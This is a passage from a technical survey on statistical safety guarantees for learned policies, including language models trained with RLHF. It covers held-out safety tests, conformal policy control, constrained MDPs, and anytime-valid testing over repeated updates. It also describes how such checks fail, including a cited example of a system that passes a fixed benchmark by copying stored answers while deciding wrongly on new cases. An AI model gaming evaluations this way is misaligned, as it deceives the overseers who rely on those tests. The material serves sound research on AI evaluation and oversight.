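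In the running example, the split leaves 200 episodes for the search and 800 for the test. Suppose the search again selects 15 kinds of prompt, giving a true violation rate of 7.5%. On average, 18 test episodes for those kinds contain a violation, but the exact binomial test accepts at most 6, so the policy would pass about once in a thousand test sets. The smaller test set also weakens the bound slightly. With 24 violations in 800 episodes, the largest bold probability the operators can approve falls from 0.37 to about 0.36.

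Thomas and colleagues offer three lower bounds for the test. One truncates large importance-weighted rewards and applies an empirical Bernstein bound, which needs no approximation. The other two are approximate. One uses Student's t, and the other uses a bootstrap, which resamples the data 2,000 times to estimate how the sample mean varies. They tested all three on artificial data with a long upper tail, which importance weights also tend to have, using 20 to 2,000 samples and 100,000 trials. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the first bound never failed. The t bound failed less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while the bootstrap stayed near 5% throughout. They call algorithms that rely on either approximate bound "semi-safe."

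These results don't carry over directly to a cost budget. When a distribution has a long upper tail, most small samples underestimate its mean. This makes a lower bound on reward cautious but an upper bound on cost too low. For the same artificial distribution and 20 samples, a standard correction for skewness puts the error rate of an upper t limit at roughly 8% instead of 5%. For a violation budget, it is safer to put a lower bound on the share of episodes without violations, as described earlier for truncated weights.

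Refusal is useful only if the operators have something acceptable to fall back on. In the 2017 insulin simulations by Thomas and colleagues, the fallback was the doctor's existing treatment. The algorithm sometimes returned a solution after one month of data, and often did after roughly 100 to 150 days. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the baseline policy as a fallback only for individuals on whom the learned rule abstains. The algorithm then tests the combined policy on held-out data.

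### A held-out test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues apply the same scheme to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on scores that approximate human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and mark separately which is more helpful and which is more harmful. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness labels, and another learns a cost from the harmfulness labels.

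The language model then trains to maximize reward, less a penalty for KL divergence from the model before reinforcement learning. Its constraint is

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the budget and

K = 4t_m/√m + 2t_n/√n.

Here m is the batch size, n is the number of prompts in the later safety test, and t_m and t_n are the corresponding quantiles of Student's t distribution. Chittepu and colleagues found the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. An adjustable penalty enforces the constraint during training.

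For the safety test, the candidate policy answers the held-out prompts and the cost network scores the answers. This is easier than testing a robot or a medical treatment because the candidate can produce new answers without any user seeing them. The test therefore needs no likelihood ratios, however long the answers are.

The training constraint is much stricter than the test. Chittepu and colleagues used η = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, so the test requires an average cost about 0.02 standard deviations below τ. If m is the 128 answers that their four processors generate per step, K is about 0.5. The training margin is therefore about 25 times as large as the test margin, mostly to allow for noise in the small batches, so a candidate that meets the training constraint should pass the test easily.

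The method returns an over-budget model only if the model's true average cost is above τ but its upper confidence limit is not, which means the limit has failed to bound the true cost. This has probability at most η because the candidate depends only on the training part of the data. Chittepu and colleagues assume the normality that the t limit requires, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. They also count "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, whichever model the operators then use.

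The printed algorithm compares the upper limit on the average cost with zero, but it should use τ, as the theorem requires. This makes no difference in the main experiment, where τ = 0.

The meaning of τ = 0 is unclear. The cost network is trained only on labels of which of two answers is more harmful, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the labels equally well. Safe RLHF, which this method builds on, adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues omit these terms, so nothing in their cost training ties zero to a human judgment that an answer is acceptable.

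The experiments trained three models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. The failure rate was estimated from 30 runs of the method with the smallest model, each on 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data. No run returned a model whose average cost was above zero on a large held-out set. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just under the allowed 10%. All 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment supports the cautious training constraint but provides no evidence about how well the test catches bad candidates.

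A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the test, and set budgets of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 on the cost network's scale. The new method's model met all five budgets. Safe RLHF, which limits average cost without the extra margin or the final test, missed the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that one run per budget is too few to establish a failure rate.

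The extra caution did not obviously make the models less useful. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated the new method's Llama model more helpful than the Safe RLHF one in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

### Calibrating how far the policy may move

A held-out test can only accept or reject a candidate policy. Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control can adjust the candidate, starting with an optimized policy that may be well over the risk budget and moving it towards a safe reference policy until the data support the adjusted version.

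For each action, the method takes the smaller of two numbers, the optimized policy's probability and β times the safe policy's probability. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the safe policy takes the bold action with probability 0.3, as before, and the optimized policy takes it with probability 0.9. Raising β moves the constrained policy from the first to the second:

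| β | Probability of the bold action | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.30 | 3.0% |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 9.0% |

Because of the rescaling, an action can become more than β times as likely as it is under the safe policy. At β = 1/3, for example, the bold action is 5/3 times as likely.

To choose β, the algorithm starts at the smallest value, where the two policies agree, and works upward. At each value it gives every recorded episode the weight w that corrects for the change of policy. It also imagines one further episode with the largest possible weight, w_max, and the worst possible cost. With costs between 0 and 1, it continues as long as

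(sum of w × C + w_max) / (sum of w + w_max) ≤ d.

The algorithm stops at the first β that breaks this condition and keeps the previous one. A larger β might satisfy the condition again, because risk need not keep rising as the policy changes, but the algorithm doesn't test any. Conformal methods normally require a loss that moves in only one direction as the control parameter changes, and dropping that requirement is one of the paper's main advances.

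Suppose 300 of the operators' 1,000 episodes contain the bold action and 30 of those 300 contain a violation. The condition becomes 31w/(1,000 + w) ≤ 0.05, where w is the bold action's weight. The largest w that satisfies it is 1.62, so the bold action's probability can rise to 0.485. The uncorrected estimate would allow 0.5, and the high-probability bound would allow only 0.37.

Sampling from the constrained policy doesn't require extra training or calculating the rescaling factor, which would be impossible for a policy over long sequences. The algorithm draws an action from one of the two policies and accepts or rejects it at random. When it draws from the safe policy, it always accepts the action if the optimized policy's likelihood ratio is at least β, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio divided by β. In the example, this takes about 1.6 draws per accepted action,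 while drawing from the optimized policy would take about five. Prinster and colleagues recommend drawing from the safe policy when β is small and from the optimized policy when β is large.

### What the conformal guarantee averages over

The extra term in Prinster and colleagues' guarantee depends on the sensitivity κ of the chosen β, roughly its expected relative change when a different episode replaces one of the recorded ones. For costs between 0 and some maximum B, the guarantee is

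average cost ≤ d + max(d, B − d) × κ.

The proof assumes that there is a safe policy within the budget, that every policy gives some probability to every action the others may take, and that some β passes the check. In the example, turning one violation into a clean episode changes β by 6% to 7%, so the theorem allows an average violation rate of about 11%. With 300 violations in 10,000 episodes, it allows about 5.6%. The theorem applies to exact weights, but when the data come from several earlier policies, the implementation approximates the weights because the exact ones involve every order in which the data could have arrived. It also estimates w_max from samples.

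The theorem overestimates the average violation rate in this example, which is 5.0% over all possible data sets. But the policy depends on the data set the operators draw. If it contains 29 or fewer violations, they raise the bold action's probability above 0.5 and exceed the budget. This happens for about 47% of data sets. About one in twenty data sets contains 21 or fewer violations and leads to a true rate of 6.8% or more.

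The theorem still holds because the overshoots and undershoots cancel. But the theorem does not guarantee that a released policy is within the budget with probability 95%, however small κ is. The averaged guarantee is useful to someone who releases many policies, each calibrated on fresh data, and cares about the total harm.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses a related method to decide whom to treat. The method limits the probability, averaged over the labelled data and the next person, that treatment makes that person's outcome worse. Jin and Egami point out that treating people at random, with a probability equal to the limit, would satisfy this without any data. Their method treats a person only when a p-value gives enough evidence against harm, so it can treat more of the people likely to benefit.

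### Experiments with conformal policy control

In the first of two policy experiments, Prinster and colleagues had a model choose its own training data from three collections of records, on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. The optimized policy favoured records on which the model was most uncertain. An artificial rule made many of those records off-limits, and the tolerance for violations was 20%. The method held the violation rate at that level while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control, possibly because the uncontrolled policy concentrated on off-limits records.

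The second experiment is the synthetic sequence-design task on which uncontrolled updates raised the violation rate above 80%. Sequences were 32 symbols long, drawn from an alphabet of 32, and scored by how well they reproduced four hidden patterns of four symbols each. A genetic algorithm generated the initial data from a single valid sequence. Prinster and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter language model on these data as the safe policy, then alternated between sampling new sequences and training on the results. Their method controlled the violation rate while the sequences still improved. At tolerances above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled version, probably because fewer proposals were invalid.

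A 60% tolerance is acceptable when a violation means a wasted laboratory test, but it is far above the 5% budget of the running example. The performance improvement may disappear at budgets that low, where the constrained policy has to stay close to the safe one.

In a third experiment, Prinster and colleagues filtered claims out of a chatbot's medical answers to limit the share of remaining claims that were false. They compared their calibration of the filter with a method that uses concentration inequalities to give a high-probability guarantee. Over 25 random splits of the data, both methods kept false claims within the limit, but the high-probability method discarded more true claims.

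### Keeping every policy within the budget in small problems

When a system has few enough states and actions to list in a table, one set of confidence bounds can cover every possible policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses such bounds to keep all the policies executed during learning within the budget, with probability at least 1 − η.

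Their algorithm counts how often it has taken each action in each state at each step of the episode. After N such visits, the estimated cost and transition probabilities have a confidence radius of √(Z/N), where

Z = ln(16|S|²|A|HK/η),

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode and K the number of episodes. The logarithm includes every entry in the table and every episode, so with probability 1 − η all the bounds hold together throughout learning. The algorithm then adds (1 + H|S|) radii to each estimated cost. This extra cost covers errors in the transition probabilities as well, since a wrong transition can lead to a costlier state.

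Any policy's expected cost is a sum over entries of this table. If all the entries are valid, the pessimistic cost of every policy is also valid, even for a policy that the algorithm picked because it looked good. The selection bias from the 20 kinds of prompt does not arise, so the algorithm can add an optimistic bonus to rewards to encourage trying actions with little data. It then uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d.

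At the start every radius is large, and there may be no policy that passes. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a policy whose cost c₀ is known and is below the budget d. The algorithm runs this policy until its pessimistic cost falls below (d + c₀)/2, halfway between its true cost and the budget.

Other policies become available gradually as uncertainty shrinks. Suppose that before each episode, the system chooses the best policy within the budget with probability α and the safe one otherwise. In the running example, these have true costs of 5% and 3%. If uncertainty adds 3 points to the first and 0.5 points to the second, the mixture's pessimistic cost is 3.5% + 4.5α points, which is within the budget for α up to 1/3. When uncertainty adds only 0.1 points to each, α can be as high as 0.95. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses such a mixture to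 prove that the set of permitted policies is not empty. The algorithm never has to compute the mixture, which would require knowing the best policy.

The total reward lost during learning, compared with always running the best policy within the budget, grows with √K and is inversely proportional to the slack d − c₀. The constants are large. In the original two-action example, with one state, one step, η = 0.05 and 10 million planned episodes, the algorithm would run the old policy for about 1.7 million episodes before trying anything else, whereas the exact binomial bound allowed a small change after 1,000 episodes.

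This proof assumes a known safe policy, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can be safe in every episode with high probability and also approach the best policy's average reward, even when there is only one state.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-violation result to systems with several rewards and examines cases where the operators know less. If they know a policy with slack but not its cost, the algorithm can estimate the cost conservatively and still avoid violations. If they know neither, the algorithm must search for such a policy, and the total violation stays below a constant however long learning continues. Liu and colleagues have a similar result for one reward, but their measure of total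 violation lets episodes under the budget offset episodes over it.

### Why these algorithms do not extend to large neural networks

A language model could probably satisfy the assumption about a safe policy, since a model that refuses every request has a low and measurable cost. The main obstacle is the table, because a language model's state is all the text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are nearly 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. Almost none of them recurs, so N stays at 0 or 1, the confidence radius never shrinks, and the algorithm would run the safe policy forever. Even with enough data, it could not solve a linear program with a variable for every state, action and step.

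The 2025 work on episode-wise safety replaces the table with a linear model, so data from one state also reduces uncertainty about others. This helps if the operators know in advance which features make costs and transitions linear. A neural network learns its own features, which change during training, and nobody has a comparable confidence radius for it that is both valid and small enough to use.

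Like the extra cost in the table, the pessimistic constraint in Chittepu and colleagues' training steers the search away from policies that only look safe. But they set its coefficient by experiment, and it accounts for neither the full set of policies the network can represent nor the order in which training visits them. Their guarantee therefore depends entirely on the 4,000 prompts held back for the final test, and on the operators using those prompts only once.

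## Controlling the chance of error over many updates

Operators who update a system weekly run a new held-out test each week, and every test is another chance to approve a policy that exceeds the risk budget.

### Adding up the chances

Suppose every candidate is over budget and passes its test with probability η, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of G candidates passes is then

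1 − (1 − η)^G.

For η = 0.05 and 20 updates this is 64%, the same as for 20 candidates tested in one search. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses the formula to show that validating each new version at a fixed confidence level fails in the long run, because the probability approaches 1 as G grows. The formula gives a worst case, since a test cannot wrongly approve a candidate that is within the budget, but the operators don't know in advance which candidates those are.

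The union bound limits the total without assuming independence. Let A_k be the event that test k approves an over-budget policy. Then

P(at least one A_k) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_G),

because the right side counts an outcome with two wrong approvals twice and the left side counts it once. Twenty tests with an error probability of 0.0025 each therefore have a total of at most 5%. If the tests were independent, the exact figure would be 4.9%, so the bound gives away very little.

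Successive updates are not independent, because the result of each test determines which policy the operators run, what data they collect and which candidate comes next. The bound still holds if each test is valid given the past. This means that, for any history up to test k, including the choice of candidate, the test passes a bad candidate with probability at most η_k. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) states this condition for a related problem. Averaging over all histories gives P(A_k) ≤ η_k, and by the union bound, the probability that any A_k occurs is at most the sum of the η_k.

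The condition holds for a test on fresh episodes but not for one that reuses episodes from the search, because the candidate's low violation count on those episodes is already part of the history.

### Spending a fixed total on an unlimited number of updates

To use equal shares, the operators must know G, the total number of updates, in advance. For an open-ended sequence, they can number the updates k = 0, 1, 2, … and give update k the share 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the total allowed chance of error. Each share equals 1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2), so every term except the first cancels and the shares add up to 1.

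The levels fall quickly, but Hoeffding's inequality needs a sample proportional to ln(1/η), which grows slowly. The table assumes a total of 0.05, a policy with an observed violation rate of 3% and a budget of 5%:

| Update | Level | Episodes that Hoeffding requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (k = 0) | 0.025 | 4,600 |
| 10th (k = 9) | 0.00045 | 9,600 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 15,300 |
| 1,000th | 0.00000005 | 21,000 |

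The tenth test needs about 2.1 times as many episodes as the first. The schedule matters more when the sample size is fixed. A candidate that produces 30 violations in 1,000 fresh episodes of its own passes the exact binomial test at each of the first five levels and fails at the sixth.

### Why the operators cannot keep testing until a candidate passes

The bounds described so far are invalid if operators respond to a failed test by collecting more episodes and checking again. Suppose a candidate's true violation rate is just above 5%. At η = 0.05, the exact binomial test passes it with no violations in 59 episodes, at most one in 93, at most two in 124 or at most three in 153. Each of these tests alone would wrongly approve the candidate slightly less than 5% of the time. But operators who start with 59 episodes and add enough to reach the next sample size after each failure approve it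 with probability 7.5% by the second check and 10.6% by the fourth.

The probability of error keeps growing with further checks. A fixed-sample bound stays within about two standard errors of the average, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average eventually strays further than that from the true mean. A candidate close enough to the limit will therefore almost certainly pass if it is checked enough times.

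A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of upper limits u₁, u₂, u₃, … with

P(μ > u_n for some n) ≤ η,

where μ is the true mean. The guarantee covers every sample size at once, so the operators may look after each episode and stop when they like.

The usual way to build one is with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from data whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. By Markov's inequality, it then reaches 1/η with probability at most η. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, accumulate evidence by multiplying such numbers together. For the hypothesis that the violation rate is at least 5%, start with evidence of 1 and multiply it after each episode by

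1 + ½(0.05 − Z),

where Z is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A clean episode multiplies the evidence by 1.025 and a violation multiplies it by 0.525. If the true rate is 5% or more, the average factor is at most 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that it ever reaches 20 to one in twenty. The reasoning is that of a gambler who starts with one coin in a game with no advantage and leaves on reaching 20 coins. The gambler's average holding cannot exceed one coin, so at most one gambler in twenty leaves with 20.

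Being able to stop at any time requires more data. A candidate with no violations now needs 122 episodes to pass instead of 59. A candidate with a true violation rate of 3% needs about 650 episodes on average, while the fixed test accepts 12 violations in 400 episodes. To obtain a confidence sequence, the operators run the same game against every possible violation rate and take the highest rate not yet ruled out.

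### Three systems and their errors

Three recent systems combine such tests with a fixed total, but they protect against different errors:

| | Statistical Gödel Machine | Dejavu | Control margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | A modified model or training procedure | A policy trained in simulation | A safety margin in a robot's controller |
| Wrong acceptance | The change brings no improvement | The policy's expected cost is over the limit | The margin's risk was never low enough during the test |
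| Data | Fresh draws for each attempt | Shared by candidates until one passes | Shared by overlapping tests |

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) of Wu and colleagues compares each candidate with the model in use so that, with high probability, the score never falls. This guarantee can be stricter or looser than a risk budget. If the score is the share of episodes without violations, SGM rejects an update that raises the violation rate from 3% to 5%, even when the budget allows it. SGM may also accept a policy well over budget if the score is reward.

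Dejavu, the method in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), tests directly whether each candidate policy meets the risk budget. It trains the candidate in a simulator, then evaluates it using real episodes from the current policy, weighted by likelihood ratios. The candidate replaces the current policy only if a confidence sequence shows that its expected cost is within the limit. An inaccurate simulator produces candidates that fail the test more often, but it doesn't affect the test's validity.

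Trakas and colleagues study a robot whose safety filter adjusts commands so that a model predicts enough clearance from obstacles. Because the model makes errors, the filter requires a margin. The robot starts with a large margin that its designers know to be safe and tests smaller ones as it drives. A certificate for a margin means that the probability of an error larger than that margin was below a level α at some point during the test. The model may predict less well where the robot later uses the margin. The method therefore sets the permitted risk, α₀, above α and assumes a known bound on how fast the risk can rise as the robot's state and commands change. A certificate counts only while the rise allowed by this bound is at most α₀ − α. This defines a trust region centered on the conditions of the test, with α₀ − α as the slack.

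### When old data may be used again

When a candidate fails, Dejavu reuses the recorded episodes to test the next one. This is valid because the candidates come from the simulator and do not depend on those episodes, so the operators could have listed them in advance. The union bound covers a list of candidates tested on the same data. The operators must fix the error level for every position on the list before the data arrive, including positions they may never reach.

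Dejavu discards the episodes after a successful test. They helped select the new policy, and the next candidate starts from that policy, so that candidate is not independent of them. According to Tangri and Calliess, the earlier scheme of Thomas and colleagues also reuses data, but its chance of an unsafe deployment grows with the number of tests. The guarantee for a version that reuses data across deployments holds only until the first deployment.

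Trakas and colleagues start a new test at regular intervals and feed every observation to all the tests still running. Each test has its own share of the total allowed chance of error, and the union bound holds even though the tests overlap. Within one test, all the candidate margins can use the same threshold because they are ordered, so an error that exceeds a large margin also exceeds every smaller one. This is similar to how a single count of violations covered every probability of the bold action.

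A fixed benchmark is more dangerous. Sun and colleagues describe a system that passes a benchmark by copying a valid analysis on every stored test case, but makes the wrong decision on every new case. Wu and colleagues show that a fixed pool can still support valid tests if each attempt draws a new random sample from it, with replacement, after the candidate is final. But the result applies only to the pool. Developers who tested a long series of chatbots this way on the same 4,000 prompts could control the chance of a wrong decision about those prompts while the chatbots slowly overfitted to them.

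Wu and colleagues ran this procedure twice on an image classifier, each time with 25,000 draws from a pool of about 50,000 images. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points and passed at a level of 0.025. The second was 0.4 points better on development data but showed no gain in the test, so the system kept the earlier model. These two attempts show that the procedure can be carried out, but they are too few to show how often it errs. Wu and colleagues now treat several earlier learning runs as exploratory because the recorded bounds do not support the reported acceptances.

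### How Dejavu and the control margins performed

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a running robot with a speed limit, a navigation task and an icy grid, each with a deliberately optimistic simulator. They allowed a 10% chance of ever deploying an over-budget policy, including 2.5 percentage points for the initial policy. Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within that allowance. CPO, which trained directly in the real environment, earned the most reward but often deployed over-budget policies. Thomas and colleagues' scheme was safe but hardly changed its policy. SPiDR, which deploys simulator-trained policies without a test, was also safe, but it earned less than Dejavu and its penalty had to be tuned for each real environment.

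These results support the method more strongly than they support the theorem. Even zero failures in 20 runs would be compatible with a true failure rate of 14%. The theorem also requires that no likelihood ratio over a run exceed a cap, here about 2.7. Dejavu clips larger ratios, which makes its estimate of a candidate's cost too low. Without clipping, the average weight would be 1, but it was 0.80 on the running task. A loss of 20% at every step could leave a discounted cost of up to 20 uncounted, which is four times the limit of 5.

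On the icy grid, the test as printed adds an allowance for costs after step 100. With the stated discount factor, this allowance is 36.6, which exceeds the limit of 1.4, so no policy could pass. The implementation presumably treats episodes as ending at step 100, which would make the allowance unnecessary.

The main practical drawback is the number of real episodes required. By Tangri and Calliess's lower bound, a candidate with an expected cost of 3 on the running task needs at least 1,060 episodes on average to pass the first test. That is slightly more than the 1,024 new episodes they allow per test. With Hoeffding's inequality, the test would need about 37,000.

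For the control margins, Trakas and colleagues simulated 200 trips through a maze for each method and set the permitted risk per step at 30%. None of their certified controllers exceeded it on any trip. Two conformal methods that control only the average over time exceeded it at some point on 99.5% and 65.5% of trips. The best certified controller finished in 51.3 seconds, compared with 54.4 for the large fixed margin. But 30% per step is a loose requirement, and the paper's bound on the chance of ever entering an unsafe state reaches 100% within five to eleven steps of the earliest possible certificate.

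### How likely an error is and how much it costs

A total error probability of 5% limits how often operators deploy an over-budget policy, but not how far over budget that policy is. If operators test each candidate on its own episodes, though, a large excess is easy to detect. With 1,000 episodes and η = 0.05, a policy with a true rate of 6% passes about one exact binomial test in 800, and one with a rate of 7.5% passes about one in a million. Most wrong approvals would therefore be of policies barely over the limit. This is less reassuring if the test's assumptions fail, or if cost comes mainly from disasters too rare to appear in the sample.

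A trust region limits how far a policy can exceed the budget. If the current policy is within the 5% budget and the candidate is within a TV distance of 0.02 of it over whole episodes, the candidate's violation rate is at most 7%, even if the test wrongly approves it. CPO's theorem also limits the excess, but under it every policy in the sequence could be over budget. An operator can use the test to limit the probability of exceeding the budget and a trust region to limit the size of the excess. The 7% limit holds only for the first wrong approval. If the over-budget policy becomes the center of the next trust region, a second error can add another 2 percentage points. The lifetime guarantee limits the chance that a first error ever occurs, but it doesn't cover errors after that.

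Wu and colleagues' simulations show that lowering the chance of error may bring little benefit. They ran 2,000 sequences of 40 proposed changes in each of four settings, where roughly half of the changes had no effect or did harm. With a separate 5% test for each change, 3.4% to 4.0% of sequences contained at least one wrong acceptance, far below the worst case of 87%. Dividing a 5% total among the tests, as SGM does, reduced this to between 0.15% and 0.20%. But at least 98.7% of the reduction came from sequences in which the only wrongly accepted changes had no effect. Both rules accepted almost no harmful changes, and SGM ended with a lower score in all four settings because it rejected more useful changes.

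The tests themselves were more valuable in a second experiment, which tuned a numerical integration method. At one error tolerance, adopting every change that looked good on eight samples led to a harmful change in 76.5% of sequences. Neither the separate tests nor SGM made any errors at that tolerance, though SGM needed nearly nine times as many evaluations as the eight-sample rule. At a stricter tolerance, the eight-sample rule made no errors either.

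### When the levels become too small

Every level in the schedule is above zero, so a good candidate can always pass with enough data, but the data per test are often limited. Suppose the operators collect 100 episodes for each candidate. The best possible result is no violations, which a policy with a 5% violation rate produces 0.59% of the time. The first two levels, 2.5% and 0.83%, are above that figure, but the third is 0.42%, so from the third update on, no candidate can pass, however safe it is.

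Wu and colleagues calculated the same effect for a weak but real improvement and at most 512 observations per test. Their test accepts the improvement 29% of the time at a level of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth level of the schedule. A better test would raise the second figure, but no valid test could exceed 14.6% with the same data. They also prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed upper limit, the expected number of acceptances is finite even over an infinite sequence of attempts. Their bound on this number is far too large to predict when acceptances will stop.

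The direct remedy is to enlarge the tests. Sun and colleagues prove that for a fixed set of test conditions, the sample size needed to pass a version with a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the update number. They study AI analysts that decide whether two drugs are equivalent or whether to launch a product feature, with a risk budget of a 5% false-positive rate. Validation uses simulated data, so large samples are easy to generate. Over ten rounds of updates, false-positive rates reached 9.8% and 18.3% without validation but stayed at or below 4.5% with it. The validated analysts kept 82% and 96% of the statistical power that ideal selection among the updates would have given.

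Dejavu also recovers some of the total error level by moving a candidate's level to the first test of the next policy when the candidate passes. A safe candidate cannot cause a wrong approval, so its level was not used. If the candidate was unsafe, the first error has already happened, and later tests cannot add to the probability of a first error. With a total of 0.075 and a success every time, the levels rise from 0.019 at the first test to 0.027 at the second and eventually to about 0.048. After a refusal, the next candidate receives only a small reserved share, so a long run of poor candidates still leaves very little for a good one.

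If operators start again with a new 5% each year, each year's guarantee is valid on its own, but the chance of at least one error over 20 independent years is again as high as 64%.

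## Constructed cases in which the guarantee fails

Some failures are easy to notice, such as a discounted bound that exceeds the largest possible cost, or a pessimistic test that rejects every policy, including the one in use. The cases below are harder to notice because every measurement looks acceptable while the true cost is over the budget. The theorems remain true, but the system breaks one of their assumptions.

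### A severe state that the sample misses

Suppose a system enters a certain state in one episode out of 10,000, and one action in that state has a cost of 100,000. The old policy takes that action with probability 0.01 and the new policy takes it with probability 0.99. The two policies agree in every other state. The expected cost per episode rises from 0.1 to 9.9.

A sample of 1,000 episodes misses the rare state with probability 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905. The operators then measure no cost and a divergence of exactly zero. Even the true divergence is far inside a trust region of radius 0.01, because the KL in the rare state is 4.5 in either direction but averages only 0.00045 over episodes. A neural network can change this way in a state absent from its training data, because the same parameters determine its behaviour in every state.

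CPO's theorem allows for the increase, because its ε is the largest average cost advantage in any state, here 98,000. It is a mistake to assume that the operators can estimate ε from the states they have seen. The change would barely count against a budget on the probability of a violation, since that probability rises by less than 0.01 percentage points.

No limit on the average KL can rule this out. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that no function of the average bounds the largest KL in a single context (for a language model, the prompt and the text so far). They take a context that the old policy reaches with probability p, and a new policy whose KL(old‖new) is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The largest KL is then 1, while the expected KL summed over a response is p, which can be arbitrarily small. This example excludes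 only bounds that shrink to zero along with the average. Giving the rare context a KL of M and a probability of x/M excludes the others, because the average stays at x while the maximum grows without limit as M increases.

Li and colleagues' algorithm excludes from training any response in which the KL at any token exceeds a threshold. The guarantee still requires the limit to hold in every context the system can reach, which a sample can't prove even if every response in it passes. In the example, a sample of 1,000 episodes would pass in full nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that drops this requirement. For outcomes between 0 and 1, it adds the probability of a rejection and the TV between the episode distributions to the allowed error. On a scale of 100,000, those two terms come to about 20, twice the increase they have to cover.

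The best remedy is to build a cap on the likelihood ratio into the policy, so that it applies in every state, visited or not. With a cap of 5/3, the new policy would take the ruinous action with probability at most 0.017, and the expected cost would rise only to 0.17. But the cap also applies where mistakes do little harm, so the system learns more slowly everywhere.

### Budgets too small to test

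If 1,000 episodes contain no violations, the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is 0.3%. This is well below a 5% budget but above a 0.01% budget, so under the smaller budget the data don't support the assumption that the starting policy is known to be safe.

If n episodes produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists the exact requirements as 299 clean trials for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, 29,956 for 0.01% and 299,572 for 0.001%. A policy with a true rate of 0.005%, half the permitted 0.01%, completes 29,956 episodes without a violation only 22% of the time. A test of the 0.01% limit that allows one violation requires about 47,400 episodes.

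*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to reinforcement learning, where 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence. It recommends enlarging the sample only while certification still looks feasible. With the exact binomial bound, this procedure keeps the stated confidence only if the operators choose in advance the single sample size at which they will certify.

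One remedy is to prove most of the inputs safe and sample only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proposes this for a failure rate of one in a billion, which would take about three billion clean runs to certify by sampling alone. If the operators could prove that 99% of situations never lead to a violation, a total budget of 0.01% would allow a rate of 1% in the remainder, and 299 clean episodes from there would be enough. Such a proof is hard to get for a large neural network, and the operators would also need a way to sample from the remaining 1%.

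Another remedy is to split a disaster into steps and test each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start the agent at each milestone in turn. If it fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and every failure in use sends it back to the beginning, they can certify with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 later attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 40 results support that bound for only 10 later attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test does not check this assumption.

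Testers can also search for violations. Kaur compares a search that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones with a fixed list of prompts that elicits harm at a rate of 0.1% from unsafe models and 0.05% from acceptable ones. One failed search gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that elicit no harm. But testers need a model known to be unsafe to measure the 90%. A failed search is also only evidence that the model is acceptable rather than unsafe, and doesn't bound the violation rate in use.

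### Actions with no data

Suppose that with probability 0.1 the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, and otherwise behaves as before. Every recorded episode gets a weight of 0.9, so importance weighting turns the old violation rate of 3% into an estimate of 2.7%. The true rate may be anywhere from 2.7% to 12.7%. The estimate falls only because the recorded episodes don't include the new action, and more data from the old policy would not correct it.

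*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) calls the missing assumption full support. Without it, the bias depends on the expected reward of the unsupported actions, as *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) notes. Because costs cannot be negative, their bias always makes the policy look safer. In the extreme case, which is the setting of *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), the old policy always takes the same action in a given state, so any change to it introduces an action without data.

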